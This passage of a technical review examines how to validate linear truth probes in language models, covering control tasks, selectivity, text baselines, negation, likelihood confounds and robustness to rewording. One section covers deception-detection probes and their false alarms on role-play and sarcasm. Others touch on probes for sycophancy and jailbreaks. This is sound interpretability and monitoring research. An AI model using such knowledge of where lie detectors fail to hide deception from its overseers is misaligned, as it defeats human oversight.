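Hewitt and Liang distinguish their random tags, which follow a rule that also holds in new sentences, from labels shuffled one by one, which follow no rule. Every probe should therefore score at chance on held-out shuffled labels, however much it can memorise. With shuffled labels as the control, selectivity on a balanced true/false task equals accuracy minus 0.5, so it adds no information beyond accuracy. A shuffled control is informative mainly when the probe's score on it differs from chance, because that suggests an error such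 as test examples in the training data.

Published selectivities are hard to compare because papers describe both controls in the same words. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) trained probes to recover the correct answers to yes/no questions about causes. The probes' accuracy was at least 0.969 on every model. Ding and Zhang describe their control labels as randomly shuffled and report selectivities of 0.302 to 0.361, but shuffling labels one by one should give about 0.47. If the accuracies and selectivities come from comparable items, the control probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7, which suggests that its random labels followed a rule that carried over to the test items. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) uses a different formula, dividing the difference between real and control accuracy by the control accuracy, so 0.9 on real labels and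 0.5 on shuffled ones give a selectivity of 0.8 instead of 0.4.

### Random labels for whole statements

A truth probe labels statements, and few statements occur twice in a dataset. To build a control task like Hewitt and Liang's, the tester must therefore assign fixed random labels to something else that recurs.

| What keeps its random label | What the probe has to recognise | What a high held-out score reveals |
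|---|---|---|
| A statement, in all its rewordings | The individual statement | Rewordings of training statements are in the test set |
| An entity, such as a city | The name | The probe can memorise names |
| A sentence pattern | The wording | The activation encodes the wording |
| A prompt template | The template | The activation encodes the template |

For the control on individual statements, the tester flips a coin for each fact and, on tails, swaps the labels of its true and false versions in every rewording. If all versions of a fact are on the same side of the split, the probe should score 50 percent on the test facts. A clearly higher score means the split leaks. Shuffling every activation's label separately would miss this leak, because two rewordings of the same sentence would get unrelated labels and recognising the sentence would not raise the probe's score. Swapping exactly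 half of the training facts is best, since a small majority of correct labels might be enough for a probe to pick up a strong truth direction.

For the control on cities, every statement about Paris gets the same label, whether it is true or false. Under a split by fact, the test cities never appear in training, so the probe scores about 50 percent whatever its capacity. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the same problem with words. The control probe can't predict the labels of unseen word types, and on some tasks this made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score. To measure memorisation, the tester has to use the same cities in training and testing but hold out a wording, for example by training on "The city of X is in Y" and testing on "X is a city in Y". A high score then means that the probe recognises cities across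 wordings, and a truth probe could use the city instead of the truth of the statement if some cities occurred mostly in true statements.

When the data is split by fact, the same countries appear in both the training and test sets. A control that gives each country one random label can therefore score well above 50 percent even if the split is sound. Its score shows how easily a truth probe could learn to rely on the country name if the dataset were unbalanced.

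The control on sentence patterns might label two of four wordings "true" and the other two "false". A probe trained on these labels will probably score close to 100 percent, because the activation at a sentence's last token usually shows how the sentence was built. Selectivity will then be zero or negative. If the dataset is balanced, this isn't evidence against the truth probe, because the wording doesn't help it predict truth. Four wordings can also be divided into two pairs in only three ways, so there are few random draws to average over.

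Labels fixed per template work the same way and can also catch a programming error. If the templates differ only after the statement, and the tester reads the activations at the full stop that ends the statement, those activations are identical under every template. Any score other than chance then means the code is reading the wrong token.

### Why a confounder passes

Shuffling the labels removes their correlation with truth and with every other property of the statements. A probe that detects a confounder therefore does well on the real labels and badly on the shuffled ones, just as a probe that detects truth would.

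A probe can have the maximum possible selectivity and still fail when the wording changes. In Marks and Tegmark's number comparison datasets, a probe that detects only whether the first number in a sentence exceeds the second would classify every statement of the form "x is larger than y" correctly. With shuffled labels its accuracy would drop to 50 percent, so its selectivity would be 50 points, the maximum. The same probe would get every "x is smaller than y" statement wrong.

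High selectivity shows that the activations carry something that correlates with the labels, and that the probe did not reach its score simply by memorising. Two papers draw stronger conclusions that do not follow from it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to show that the representation genuinely encodes the property. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* takes strong selectivity as a sign that a model captures information rather than surface correlations.

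*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses shuffled labels only to check that labels and activations are associated at all. To control for surface patterns, it varies the phrasing of its stories, holds out whole types of scenario and compares the probe with a classifier given only word features. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* included a shuffled-label control and a length control, but its direction's performance still fell to near chance on paraphrases.

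### Shuffling within groups

A random-label control can detect a confounder if the shuffling preserves the confounder's link to the labels. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, provide a good example, although their probes don't predict truth. They had a language model reason step by step, then copied single activations from this reasoning into a second run where the model had to answer immediately. The probes predict whether a copied activation makes that answer correct. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well from the token's position alone.

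They ran two controls. The first gives every activation at a given position the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by recognising positions. The second shuffles the real labels among the activations at the same position. This keeps each position's true success rate but assigns the successes to questions at random, so a probe can score above chance only by predicting the success rate from the position.

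| Average over 25 tasks | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Selectivity, one random label per position | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity, labels shuffled within positions | 0.284 | 0.263 |

Subtracting the last row from the first gives average AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.53 for a probe that uses position alone. The effect of position is large on some tasks. On Multistep Arithmetic, LLaMA's probe scored 0.88 and the control with labels shuffled within positions scored 0.70, so position could account for about half of the probe's lead over chance.

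Researchers testing a truth direction can do the same with the last word of the statement. Shuffling the labels only among statements that end in the same country name, such as "China" or "France", preserves each country's share of true statements. If the control probe scores above 0.5 on held-out facts, the country name helps to predict the label. When a confounder determines the label completely, as when every statement with "not" is false, shuffling within groups changes nothing. The control probe then matches the real probe, and selectivity is correctly zero, because such data can't show whether the probe detects truth or the word "not".

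This only works for confounders that the tester has thought of and can sort statements by. It offers no protection against the others.

### Control accuracy also depends on the model

Selectivity is not a clean measure of a probe's capacity, because control accuracy also depends on the model being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) compared GPT-2, a small language model, with a copy whose weights had been reset at random, using the same kinds of probes and random word tags for both. A multilayer probe learned 69.6 percent of the random tags from the trained model but only 45.7 percent from the reset one, and a logistic regression learned 48.8 and 35.8 percent. The tags are arbitrary, but training apparently makes the words themselves easier for a probe to recognise.

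Selectivity can therefore change for reasons unrelated to the property of interest. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 versus 97.2 percent) but more selective (31.4 versus 26.0). They attribute the higher selectivity to words being harder to identify in the second layer. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* reports negative selectivity for two measures of sentence structure throughout the training of two small models. Selectivity rose steadily, so the models did learn about sentence structure, but word identity was always easier to read.

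The same thing could happen between two wordings of a fact. "France is the country where the city of Paris lies" has the city name near the end, so the last token's activation may identify the city better than in "The city of Paris is in France". A control with one label per city would then score higher on the first wording, and selectivity would fall even if the truth direction worked equally well on both. It is safer to report the real and control scores separately, and to compare selectivities only between probes that read the same activations.

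Pimentel and colleagues suggest keeping the real labels and degrading the representation instead. They replaced each vector from the language model BERT with one that depends only on the word, not its sentence, and estimated how much information about the labels was lost. BERT's vectors carried more information about parts of speech than a standard set of word vectors in only five of eleven languages. For truth probes, the closest equivalent is a classifier that is given only the text.

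### Models with random weights

An untrained model provides another degraded representation. It has the same architecture and reads the same tokens as the trained model, but its weights are random, so they store no facts, such as the location of Paris. If a probe can separate true from false statements using its activations, the wording of the dataset must contain a cue.

Bao and colleagues got near-chance results with random weights on just one topic, classes of animals, and one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Their difference-of-means probe had an AUROC of 0.58, and their other three kinds of probe had 0.52 or less. All four had an AUROC of 1.0 on the trained weights.

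Random weights are a much stronger baseline on other tasks. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, and a linear probe on its output tagged parts of speech with 96.3 percent accuracy, almost the same as on ELMo's trained second layer. A word's part of speech can usually be predicted from the word alone, and a random network preserves enough information to identify the word. Identifying the word "Paris" doesn't help predict whether a statement about Paris is true, at least in a well-balanced dataset. This is probably why the gap between trained and random weights is much larger for truth.

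An AUROC near 0.5 with random weights doesn't rule out confounders, for two reasons. The trained model may have learned to represent one, such as whether a claim is commonly believed or whether two names often occur together, and random weights would remove it along with truth. The random network may also carry so little information about earlier words to the last token that the probe misses a cue in the statements. A tester can check for this second problem by adding a cue, for instance by starting every true statement with "Indeed," and every false one with "Well,". If the probe still can't separate the two groups, its failure on the original statements is no evidence that they are free of cues.

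## Surface features that can pass for truth

Suppose every true statement in a training set is short and every false one is long. A probe that reads length will do as well on this set as a probe that reads truth. Since shuffled labels can't expose a confounder like this, the tester has to look for it directly:

1. List what differs between the true and the false training texts: words, word order, length, punctuation, negation, tone, and how predictable the text is.
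2. Train classifiers on the text alone and on the model's embedding layer, and see how well they predict the labels.
3. For each feature still under suspicion, build a test set in which it runs against truth, and see which of the two the probe follows.

The second step takes little effort and detects cues in the words themselves. It usually misses negation and likelihood, two of the best-documented confounders of truth probes, so these need a test set of their own.

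### Classifiers that see only the text

The usual text baseline is a logistic regression on word counts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which studies probes for unsafe prompts, counts how often each word occurs in the text, scales up the counts of rare words relative to common ones (a scheme called TF-IDF), and fits one weight per word so that the weighted sum predicts the label. This is the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, with word counts in place of activations. The paper compares four inputs: single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and the number of characters alone. It uses the best of the four as its baseline, which is fair because a weak baseline makes the probe look better than it is.

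A classifier that counts single words can miss surface cues that depend on word order. It gives "seventy-two is larger than fifty-one" and "fifty-one is larger than seventy-two" the same score because they contain the same words, so it can't use the first number as a cue. A classifier that counts adjacent pairs can, because a pair such as "seventy-two is" shows which number comes first.

A classifier that uses only word counts should fail on balanced statements about cities. It scores each statement by adding a weight for the city to a weight for the country. The two true statements (Paris with France, Warsaw with Poland) together contain the same words as the two false ones (Paris with Poland, Warsaw with France). The two pairs therefore have the same total score, and no choice of weights can score both true statements above both false ones. A probe that separates them this way must be using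 information about how the city and country are paired.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) requires a probe to beat both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label before it counts as evidence of information inside the model. The figure to report is the probe's lead over the stronger of these two baselines. The paper's text features include digits, commas, capitalised words and whether a year appears. These features are worth checking in hand-written statements such as the scientific facts in the True-False collection.

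The advantage of activation probes over text classifiers varies widely by concept. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 from word patterns alone for toxic text and for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Slurs and stock attack phrases identify such texts. In *The Point of No Return* (2026), text classifiers stayed near chance at predicting when a model's written reasoning commits to a deception, while activations carried a useful signal.

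*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares an activation probe with a word-count classifier at detecting sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. On factual questions, the word-count classifier detected sycophancy in Gemma-3-12B's responses with an AUROC of 0.97, and across that model's datasets the probe was only 0.01 to 0.03 better. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe led by 0.03 to 0.08. The paper attributes the lead to structure "not recoverable from text alone", which is too strong because a model computes its activations from the text. The lead only measures what the word-count classifier missed, which could be sycophancy itself or a subtler cue such as word order.

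A second baseline is a linear probe on the embedding layer, where a model turns each token into its first vector. At this layer, a token's vector contains no information about the other tokens. In a Llama model the full stop has the same vector in every statement, so a probe on the last token would score exactly 0.5 whatever cues the sentences contain. The tester has to average the vectors of all the tokens instead. A linear probe on this average is similar to a classifier trained on counts of each word, but related words have similar vectors, so a cue learned from the city names in the training facts can carry over to new names.

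*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) sorts texts by ten emotions. A probe at layer 11 scored 63.6 percent, compared with baselines of 54.5 percent for the embedding layer and 54.6 percent for word counts. With shuffled labels the score was 10.6 percent, so a tester who ran only that control would have credited the model with a lead of 53 points instead of 9.

A text baseline can also be low because it had too little training data. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the word-count classifier for toxicity had an AUROC of 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled texts but only 0.836 with 500. Most truth datasets are small too, so plotting the baseline against the amount of training data is a useful way to check whether it is still rising.

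If the baseline is high, the tester can see why by listing the words with the largest weights. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, prefers linear classifiers to neural ones for this reason. Each word has one weight, so if the tester deletes the words with the largest weights, the drop in performance is easy to interpret. However, such a classifier models no word order beyond short sequences.

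### Turning a cue against the label

A text baseline shows that a cue is available, but the probe may not use that cue even if a word-count classifier does. To check whether the probe uses it, the tester needs statements in which the cue and the label disagree.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predict, along three axes, which capabilities a user's query calls for, using 220 queries with misleading surface cues. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B got all three axes right for 60.5 percent of the queries, compared with 35.9 to 38.6 percent for three text-only classifiers. One of these classifiers used sentence embeddings from another language model, which makes it a much stronger baseline than word counts. The probes clearly weren't relying on the same cues as the baselines, but with a success rate of 60.5 percent, they could easily have been relying on other cues.

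An AUROC near 1 on such a set means that a truth probe follows truth, and an AUROC near 0 means that it follows the cue. A result near 0.5 is ambiguous. The probe may weigh truth and the cue about equally, or the new statements may differ so much from the training data that neither carries over. Refitting the direction and testing on a third set without the cue can help distinguish these two cases. Changing only one feature at a time also helps. For a probe trained on "larger than" statements, "smaller than" statements make a good reversed set because only one word changes and the numbers stay the same.

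### Negation

Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth value and leaves every other word in place. A feature that depends only on the names in the sentence, and that correlates with truth in the original statements, will therefore correlate with falsehood in their negations. In Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments, which used LLaMA-30B according to the summary *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, the probes that scored below chance on negated facts had evidently learned some feature of this kind.

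Bürger and colleagues explain the failure with two directions. They approximate the activation of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average activation of the dataset the statement belongs to, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is the polarity, +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both polarities. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

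| Statement | τ | p | τ·p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Poland. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Poland. | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column gives the truth value each sentence would have without the word "not", which is +1 whenever Paris appears with France. So t_P encodes whether the city and the country belong together, which fits Marks and Tegmark's idea of a close-association feature. It does not encode whether a sentence is negated, because affirmative and negated statements are in separate datasets and μ absorbs that difference.

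Bürger and colleagues fit both directions by least squares, with equally many statements from each dataset. If half the statements in each dataset are true, the solution is simple. Let d_A be the mean activation of true affirmative statements minus that of false ones, averaged over topics, and let d_N be the same difference for negated statements. Then

t_G = (d_A + d_N)/4 and t_P = (d_A − d_N)/4

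At layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, t_G separates true from false statements of both polarities with an AUROC of 0.98.

They also checked whether two directions are enough. They subtracted each dataset's average activation, then averaged its true and false statements separately, which removes most of the variation unrelated to truth. Two directions accounted for more than 60 percent of the variance in these averages, and their cosine similarities with t_G and t_P were 0.98 and 0.97. The same two directions account for only about 10 percent of the variance in the raw activations. Most of that variance is therefore unrelated to truth in either sense, and a probe can pick up many other features.

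A probe or a model may also respond to the presence of an extra word rather than to its meaning. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested this with pairs of harmful and safe statements that differ by a "not", and a control version in which the meaningless string "ttt" replaces the "not". They measured how consistently probes treated the two sides of each pair in 16 models. Replacing "not" with "ttt" lowered the scores of models that had consistently separated harmful from safe statements, but not those of the other models. This suggests that the first group used the meaning of "not".

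A tester can use the same idea by adding sentences such as "The city of Paris is ttt in France" to the test set. A truth direction should give them roughly the same scores as the affirmative originals. The result needs some caution because a nonsense string may confuse the model, and because Sadiekh and colleagues studied harmfulness, not truth.

### The two directions through the layers

Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 because true and false statements are furthest apart there. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* repeats the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a closely related model with 32 layers, and the results change with depth.

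Probes trained on 1,116 affirmative city statements classified held-out affirmative statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means they almost always ranked false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. In the middle layers this reversal disappeared, and the probes worked well on negated statements too.

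The shares of variance explained by the two directions show the same pattern. At layer 7, t_P explains about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explains about 33%. In later layers, t_G explains more than t_P, whose share declines.

These shares explain the reversal. As in the two-number example for matched statements, a direction fitted on one polarity reverses on the other while t_P is stronger than t_G, and works on it once t_G is stronger. Marks and Tegmark saw the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. Their city statements and the negations separated in opposite directions in early layers, at right angles somewhat later, and finally in the same direction.

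*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* concludes that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity. Going by the table above, it is more exact to say that they capture whether the city and country match, and that the model processes "not" only some layers later. That order would be natural, although none of these experiments traced the steps directly. The paper also describes the two-dimensional picture as a stage the model passes through at around layer 12 rather than a universal property of truth directions. The evidence supports this for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's four models have between 2 and 9 billion parameters, so larger ones could differ.

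Bao and colleagues emphasize the model instead. Their probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The trend is clear, but they read each model at only one layer (12 or 13 in the smaller models and 33 in the 70-billion-parameter ones). In Llama-3.1-8B, that layer is close to the point where t_P and t_G are equally strong. The probes might have succeeded on the remaining topics too if they had been applied two or three layers later.

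So some of the difference between models could be a difference between layers. Layers probably don't explain all of it, because at their chosen layers Marks and Tegmark found "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separating in opposite directions in LLaMA-2-13B but in a common direction in LLaMA-2-70B. Testing every layer of Bao and colleagues' eight models would show how much of the difference between models remains.

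A large separation between true and false statements of one polarity can come from t_P as easily as from t_G. It is better to choose the layer using only the training facts, by checking where a direction fitted on affirmative statements also separates true from false negated statements.

### Likely text and true text

A language model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole statement. True statements tend to be more probable than false ones, so a direction that separates probable from improbable text could look like a truth direction.

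Marks and Tegmark computed the correlation r between a statement's truth value and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it. The last column below gives the AUROC that the log probability would have on its own, calculated from r as Φ(√2·r/√(1 − r²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This assumes that the log probability is normally distributed with the same spread for true and false statements.

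| Dataset | r | AUROC of log probability alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Spanish words | 0.95 | above 0.999 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 | 0.13 |
| Negated Spanish words | −0.89 | 0.003 |

A probe could therefore score almost perfectly on the two affirmative datasets by using only likelihood. A word-count baseline would not detect this, because the probability of "France" after "The city of Paris is in" depends on what the model has learned about Paris. The AUROC of the statement's log probability is a useful extra baseline, and computing that probability takes one pass through the model.

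The negated datasets have the opposite sign because "France" is still the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". Likelihood therefore behaves much like t_P. If a probe reverses on negated statements, it may be detecting association or likelihood, and the tester can't determine which from negation alone.

To separate likelihood from truth, Marks and Tegmark built a dataset of text that is neither true nor false. It contains 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens written by LLaMA-13B, each ending with either the token the model ranked most likely or the one it ranked hundredth. Probes trained to distinguish the two kinds of ending could also tell true statements from false ones in the dataset of Spanish words, where the probable statements are also the true ones. They did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones.

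This shows that the direction for likely endings is not a truth direction, but a given truth probe could still partly depend on likelihood. The results on pairs of datasets with opposite correlations are better evidence, because a probe that used only likelihood would classify the Spanish-word statements correctly and get nearly all of their negations wrong. Likelihood can't explain why the direction t_G has an AUROC close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements, even for topics left out of its training data.

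A tester can also apply the truth direction to the passages with likely and unlikely endings. These passages are neither true nor false, so an AUROC well away from 0.5 would mean that likelihood affects the score. Marks and Tegmark tested their probes only on true and false statements.

One result from Marks and Tegmark's experiments with adding directions to LLaMA-2-13B's activations is still puzzling. The difference-of-means direction from the likely and unlikely endings moved the model's answers on false statements 70 percent of the way to "true", close to the 77 percent for the direction from affirmative city statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the choice of test statements may be responsible. They tested all of these interventions on the affirmative Spanish-word statements, where likelihood and truth have a correlation of 0.95, so pushing the model towards "probable" could have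 much the same effect as pushing it towards "true". Repeating the intervention on the negated Spanish-word statements would separate the two effects.

### The style of a lie

Probes for deception face a similar problem, because lies in training data tend to come with recognisable features, such as a character with something to hide, high stakes or an excuse. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two existing probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on responses that keep these features but contain no deception. In these responses, the model openly plays a game, plays a character or handles somebody else's words. One probe, Instructed-Pairs, was trained on facts that the model completes under instructions to be honest or deceptive. The other, Roleplaying, was trained on text in which characters have an incentive to lie. Every response in the new sets counts as honest, so any that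 a probe flags as deceptive is a false positive.

| What the model does | Why this isn't deception | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Completes a fact sarcastically | The irony is obvious | 87–100%, both probes |
| Plays "wrong answers only" | The user asked for wrong answers | 87–100%, both probes |
| Recites a lie as an actor in rehearsal | The line belongs to the script | 87–100%, both probes |
| Speaks as a medieval peasant | The character knows no better | 96% Roleplaying, 4% Instructed-Pairs |
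| Speaks as an alien new to Earth | The character knows no better | Below 36%, both probes |
| Paraphrases or translates a lie | The text is someone else's | Below 36%, both probes |

A set of counterfactual prompts also produced false-alarm rates between 87 and 100 percent. The Roleplaying probe raised more false alarms than the other probe throughout. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to role-play, incorrect information or deception as a topic, rather than to an intention to deceive. They limit this conclusion to these two probes and this model.

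Some of these alarms wouldn't be errors for a truth direction. A sarcastic claim that nobody has heard of the Mona Lisa is false, so a low truth score for it is correct. In the published example, the peasant explains that the human eye can see evil spirits, which is also false, yet the Instructed-Pairs probe flagged only 4 percent of the peasant's answers. Falsehood alone therefore can't explain what this probe detects, and the manner of the answer probably plays a part. The alien is less informative here, because its published example correctly names Russia as the largest country.

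The contrast between reciting a lie and translating one may be weaker evidence that framing matters than it seems, even though the lies come from the same source. The published paraphrases and translations end with neutral comments, such as a note that the new version conveys the same meaning. The probes score every token of a response and take the mean, so these comments dilute the score and could by themselves lower the false-alarm rate. The Instructed-Pairs probe was also tested under different conditions from its training, which used activations from unfinished facts rather than averages over whole responses.

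The design also lacks deceptive responses in the same styles. If a rehearsal scene shifts all of a probe's scores upwards, the probe will falsely flag every honest line, but it may still score real deceptions higher. The tester can't compute an AUROC from honest examples alone, and so can't tell whether the scores have only shifted or the direction has stopped working.

A version for truth probes would put both a true and a false statement into every style. For example, the actor could rehearse both "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Poland". The tester can then report the AUROC within each style and the accuracy at the frozen threshold, as for any other change of form. "Wrong answers only" needs extra care because the false answer is also the one that follows the instruction.

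## Rewording, misspelling and translating the statement

A tester can't list in advance every surface feature that a probe might use, but rewording or translating the whole statement changes many of them at once while keeping the truth value the same. Some of the worst results for truth directions come from these experiments, with AUROCs falling from nearly 1 to not much above 0.5. However, several of these results probably have causes other than a direction that depends on wording.

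### Which rewrites keep the meaning

The common kinds of rewrite differ in how much of the text they change and in how they go wrong.

| Rewrite | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | The city of Paris lies in France. | A near-synonym makes a different claim |
| Changed syntax | France is the country where the city of Paris lies. | Little, if the pattern is fixed |
| Back-translation | The city of Paris is located in France. | The sentence comes back unchanged, or without a detail |
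| Typing errors | The ctiy of Paris is in Frnace. | One name turns into another |
| Unusual word order | In France, the city of Paris is. | The program misreads a long sentence |
| Translation | Die Stadt Paris liegt in Frankreich. | The program translates a name it should have kept |

Changing the syntax is the least likely of these to alter whether a statement is true, if the sentences follow a fixed pattern. Substituting words is about as safe if the tester chooses the replacements. A program that picks synonyms automatically might replace "city" with "capital", which would keep a true statement about Paris true but make a true one about Lyon false.

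Random typing errors rarely change a statement's meaning, but one wrong letter can turn "Tehran is in Iran" into "Tehran is in Iraq". A tester can prevent this by comparing each altered name with a list of real names and drawing a new error if it matches one. This is better than keeping errors out of names altogether, which would leave unaltered the words that determine whether the statement is true.

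Many translation errors involve names. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tried several translation programs on short factual questions. Some turned the company name "Future Shop" into the Hindi for "shop of the future", and one failed to recognise "Rd" as an abbreviation of "Road". They chose GPT-4o-mini, and a hand check of 600 translated question-answer pairs in German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu found about 90 percent correct. Most of the errors were variant spellings of names rather than wrong meanings.

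Translating the text back into English is a cheaper check. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) used it for French and Amharic and counted 96 percent of the translations as accurate. However, the method can miss an error that is reversed in the translation back. For example, a program that turns "Future Shop" into "shop of the future" in Hindi may well turn it back into "Future Shop".

Translated statements can be ungrammatical even when the names are right. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) used 1,500 claims that exist in eight languages, from a collection that inserts nouns into sentence templates without inflecting them. The Polish claim that Croatia borders Bulgaria therefore ends in "Bułgaria", although Polish grammar requires a different case. Such errors occur in both true and false claims, so a probe can't use them to tell the two apart, but they make the text less familiar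 to the model.

Translation errors can lower the AUROC of even a perfect direction. Suppose a direction with an AUROC of 1 is tested on translations, and one in ten contains a wrong name. A wrong name makes a true statement false but usually leaves a false one false. One in ten of the statements labelled true then scores like a false one, and the AUROC falls to 0.95. Errors at this rate therefore can't explain a fall to 0.6.

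If the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, is broken, performance can fall to chance. The first tokeniser that Ahmad and colleagues loaded for DeepSeek-67B silently deleted all non-Latin script, so every Arabic, Chinese and Russian prompt became the same empty text. The AUROC of the model's answers in Chinese was 0.501, compared with 0.855 with a working tokeniser. A tester can catch this fault by converting every prompt into tokens and back, then checking that the result matches the original text.

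### Misspelled and reordered text

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* reports the largest experiment on altered wording, with more than 2,000 probes on ten models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. It uses the True-False collection and three datasets of questions, each joined to one of its possible answers: MMLU (school and professional exams), OpenBookQA (science questions that need some reasoning) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

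The researchers altered these texts in several ways:

- They made between one and five random typing errors.
- They inserted stray punctuation marks, from one every 25 characters to one every 5.
- They moved clauses around until the sentence sounded like Yoda, the *Star Wars* character.
- They negated the statements, and reversed the labels to match.
- They translated the texts into French and Spanish by machine.

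The list doesn't include ordinary paraphrases. The researchers explain that it is hard to automatically generate paraphrases that keep the meaning and are unfamiliar enough to the model.

They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity. For a text of N tokens u₁, ..., u_N, this is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, ..., uᵢ₋₁))

where P is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. For the OLMo models, whose training text is public, the researchers could check this measure against the training text itself. Altered versions of the True-False statements had higher perplexity if their six-token sequences were rarer in that text (the correlation was −0.69).

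The researchers tried three ways of separating true statements from false ones. Two are probes on the last token's activation, one linear and one a small neural network. The third, P(True), uses a prompt with six worked examples to have the model judge whether the statement is correct or incorrect, and compares the probabilities of the two answers. The researchers refitted the probes on each altered version of a dataset, so a fall in AUROC means true and false statements became harder to separate at that layer.

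On the unaltered True-False statements, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the AUROCs of all versions of a dataset against their average perplexity. The table gives the slopes, and a more negative slope means that AUROC falls faster as perplexity rises.

| Model | Linear probe, True-False | Neural probe, True-False | P(True), True-False | Neural probe, MMLU |
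|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.47 | −0.71 | −0.12 | −0.47 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 | −1.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 | −1.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 | −5.30 |
| OLMo-7B (base) | −0.79 | −1.45 | −0.07 | −0.40 |
| OLMo-7B (instruct) | −0.84 | −1.37 | −0.54 | −0.49 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −0.69 | −0.68 | −0.70 | −1.66 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.70 | −1.20 |
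| Gemma-3-4B | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 | +0.29 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.08 |

For the Llama and OLMo models, every slope in the table is negative. With the neural probe on Llama-3.1-8B, the decline was steepest on MMLU, followed by OpenBookQA (−0.77), TruthfulQA (−0.46) and True-False. The study reports the same pattern for all models, but most of its slopes for Gemma are close to zero. Several of the Gemma slopes for the linear probe are listed as 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00, which may mean that the probe never worked on those activations.

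### How much the slopes can tell

The slope of −5.30 can't be standardised in the usual sense, although the paper calls its slopes standardised, because a standardised slope with one predictor equals the correlation and can't be below −1. Percentage points of AUROC per unit of perplexity would fit the numbers.

If that is the unit, comparing slopes between datasets or models is risky. If typing errors triple the perplexity of two topics, from 5 to 15 and from 20 to 60, and the AUROC falls by 20 points in both, the slopes are −20/10 = −2.0 and −20/40 = −0.5, although the harm is the same. MMLU's topics show a similar pattern. Professional medicine has a perplexity of 5.0 and a slope of −2.25, while moral disputes has a perplexity of 21.0 and a slope of −0.44. The researchers were surprised that topics more familiar to the model are not more robust. The unit may explain much of this result,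 and recomputing the slopes with the logarithm of perplexity would be a simple way to check.

The same doubt applies to the result that Llama-3.1-70B is the least robust model, because larger models usually assign lower perplexity to the same text. The choice of layers is a second problem. The researchers tried layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth layer from the end and the last one. In an 80-layer model, this skips every layer between layer 28 and the eighth from the end. They also chose the layer that worked best on the unaltered text and kept it for the altered versions. If the model needs more layers to process a misspelled sentence, the probe was applied at too early a layer.

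The P(True) results make this more plausible. As the Llama models grow from 3 to 70 billion parameters, the slope for the model's own answers on True-False flattens from −0.71 to −0.37, while the slope for the neural probe steepens. The largest model can evidently still use information about altered statements that the probe at the chosen layer doesn't capture.

### Brittle knowledge or poor reading

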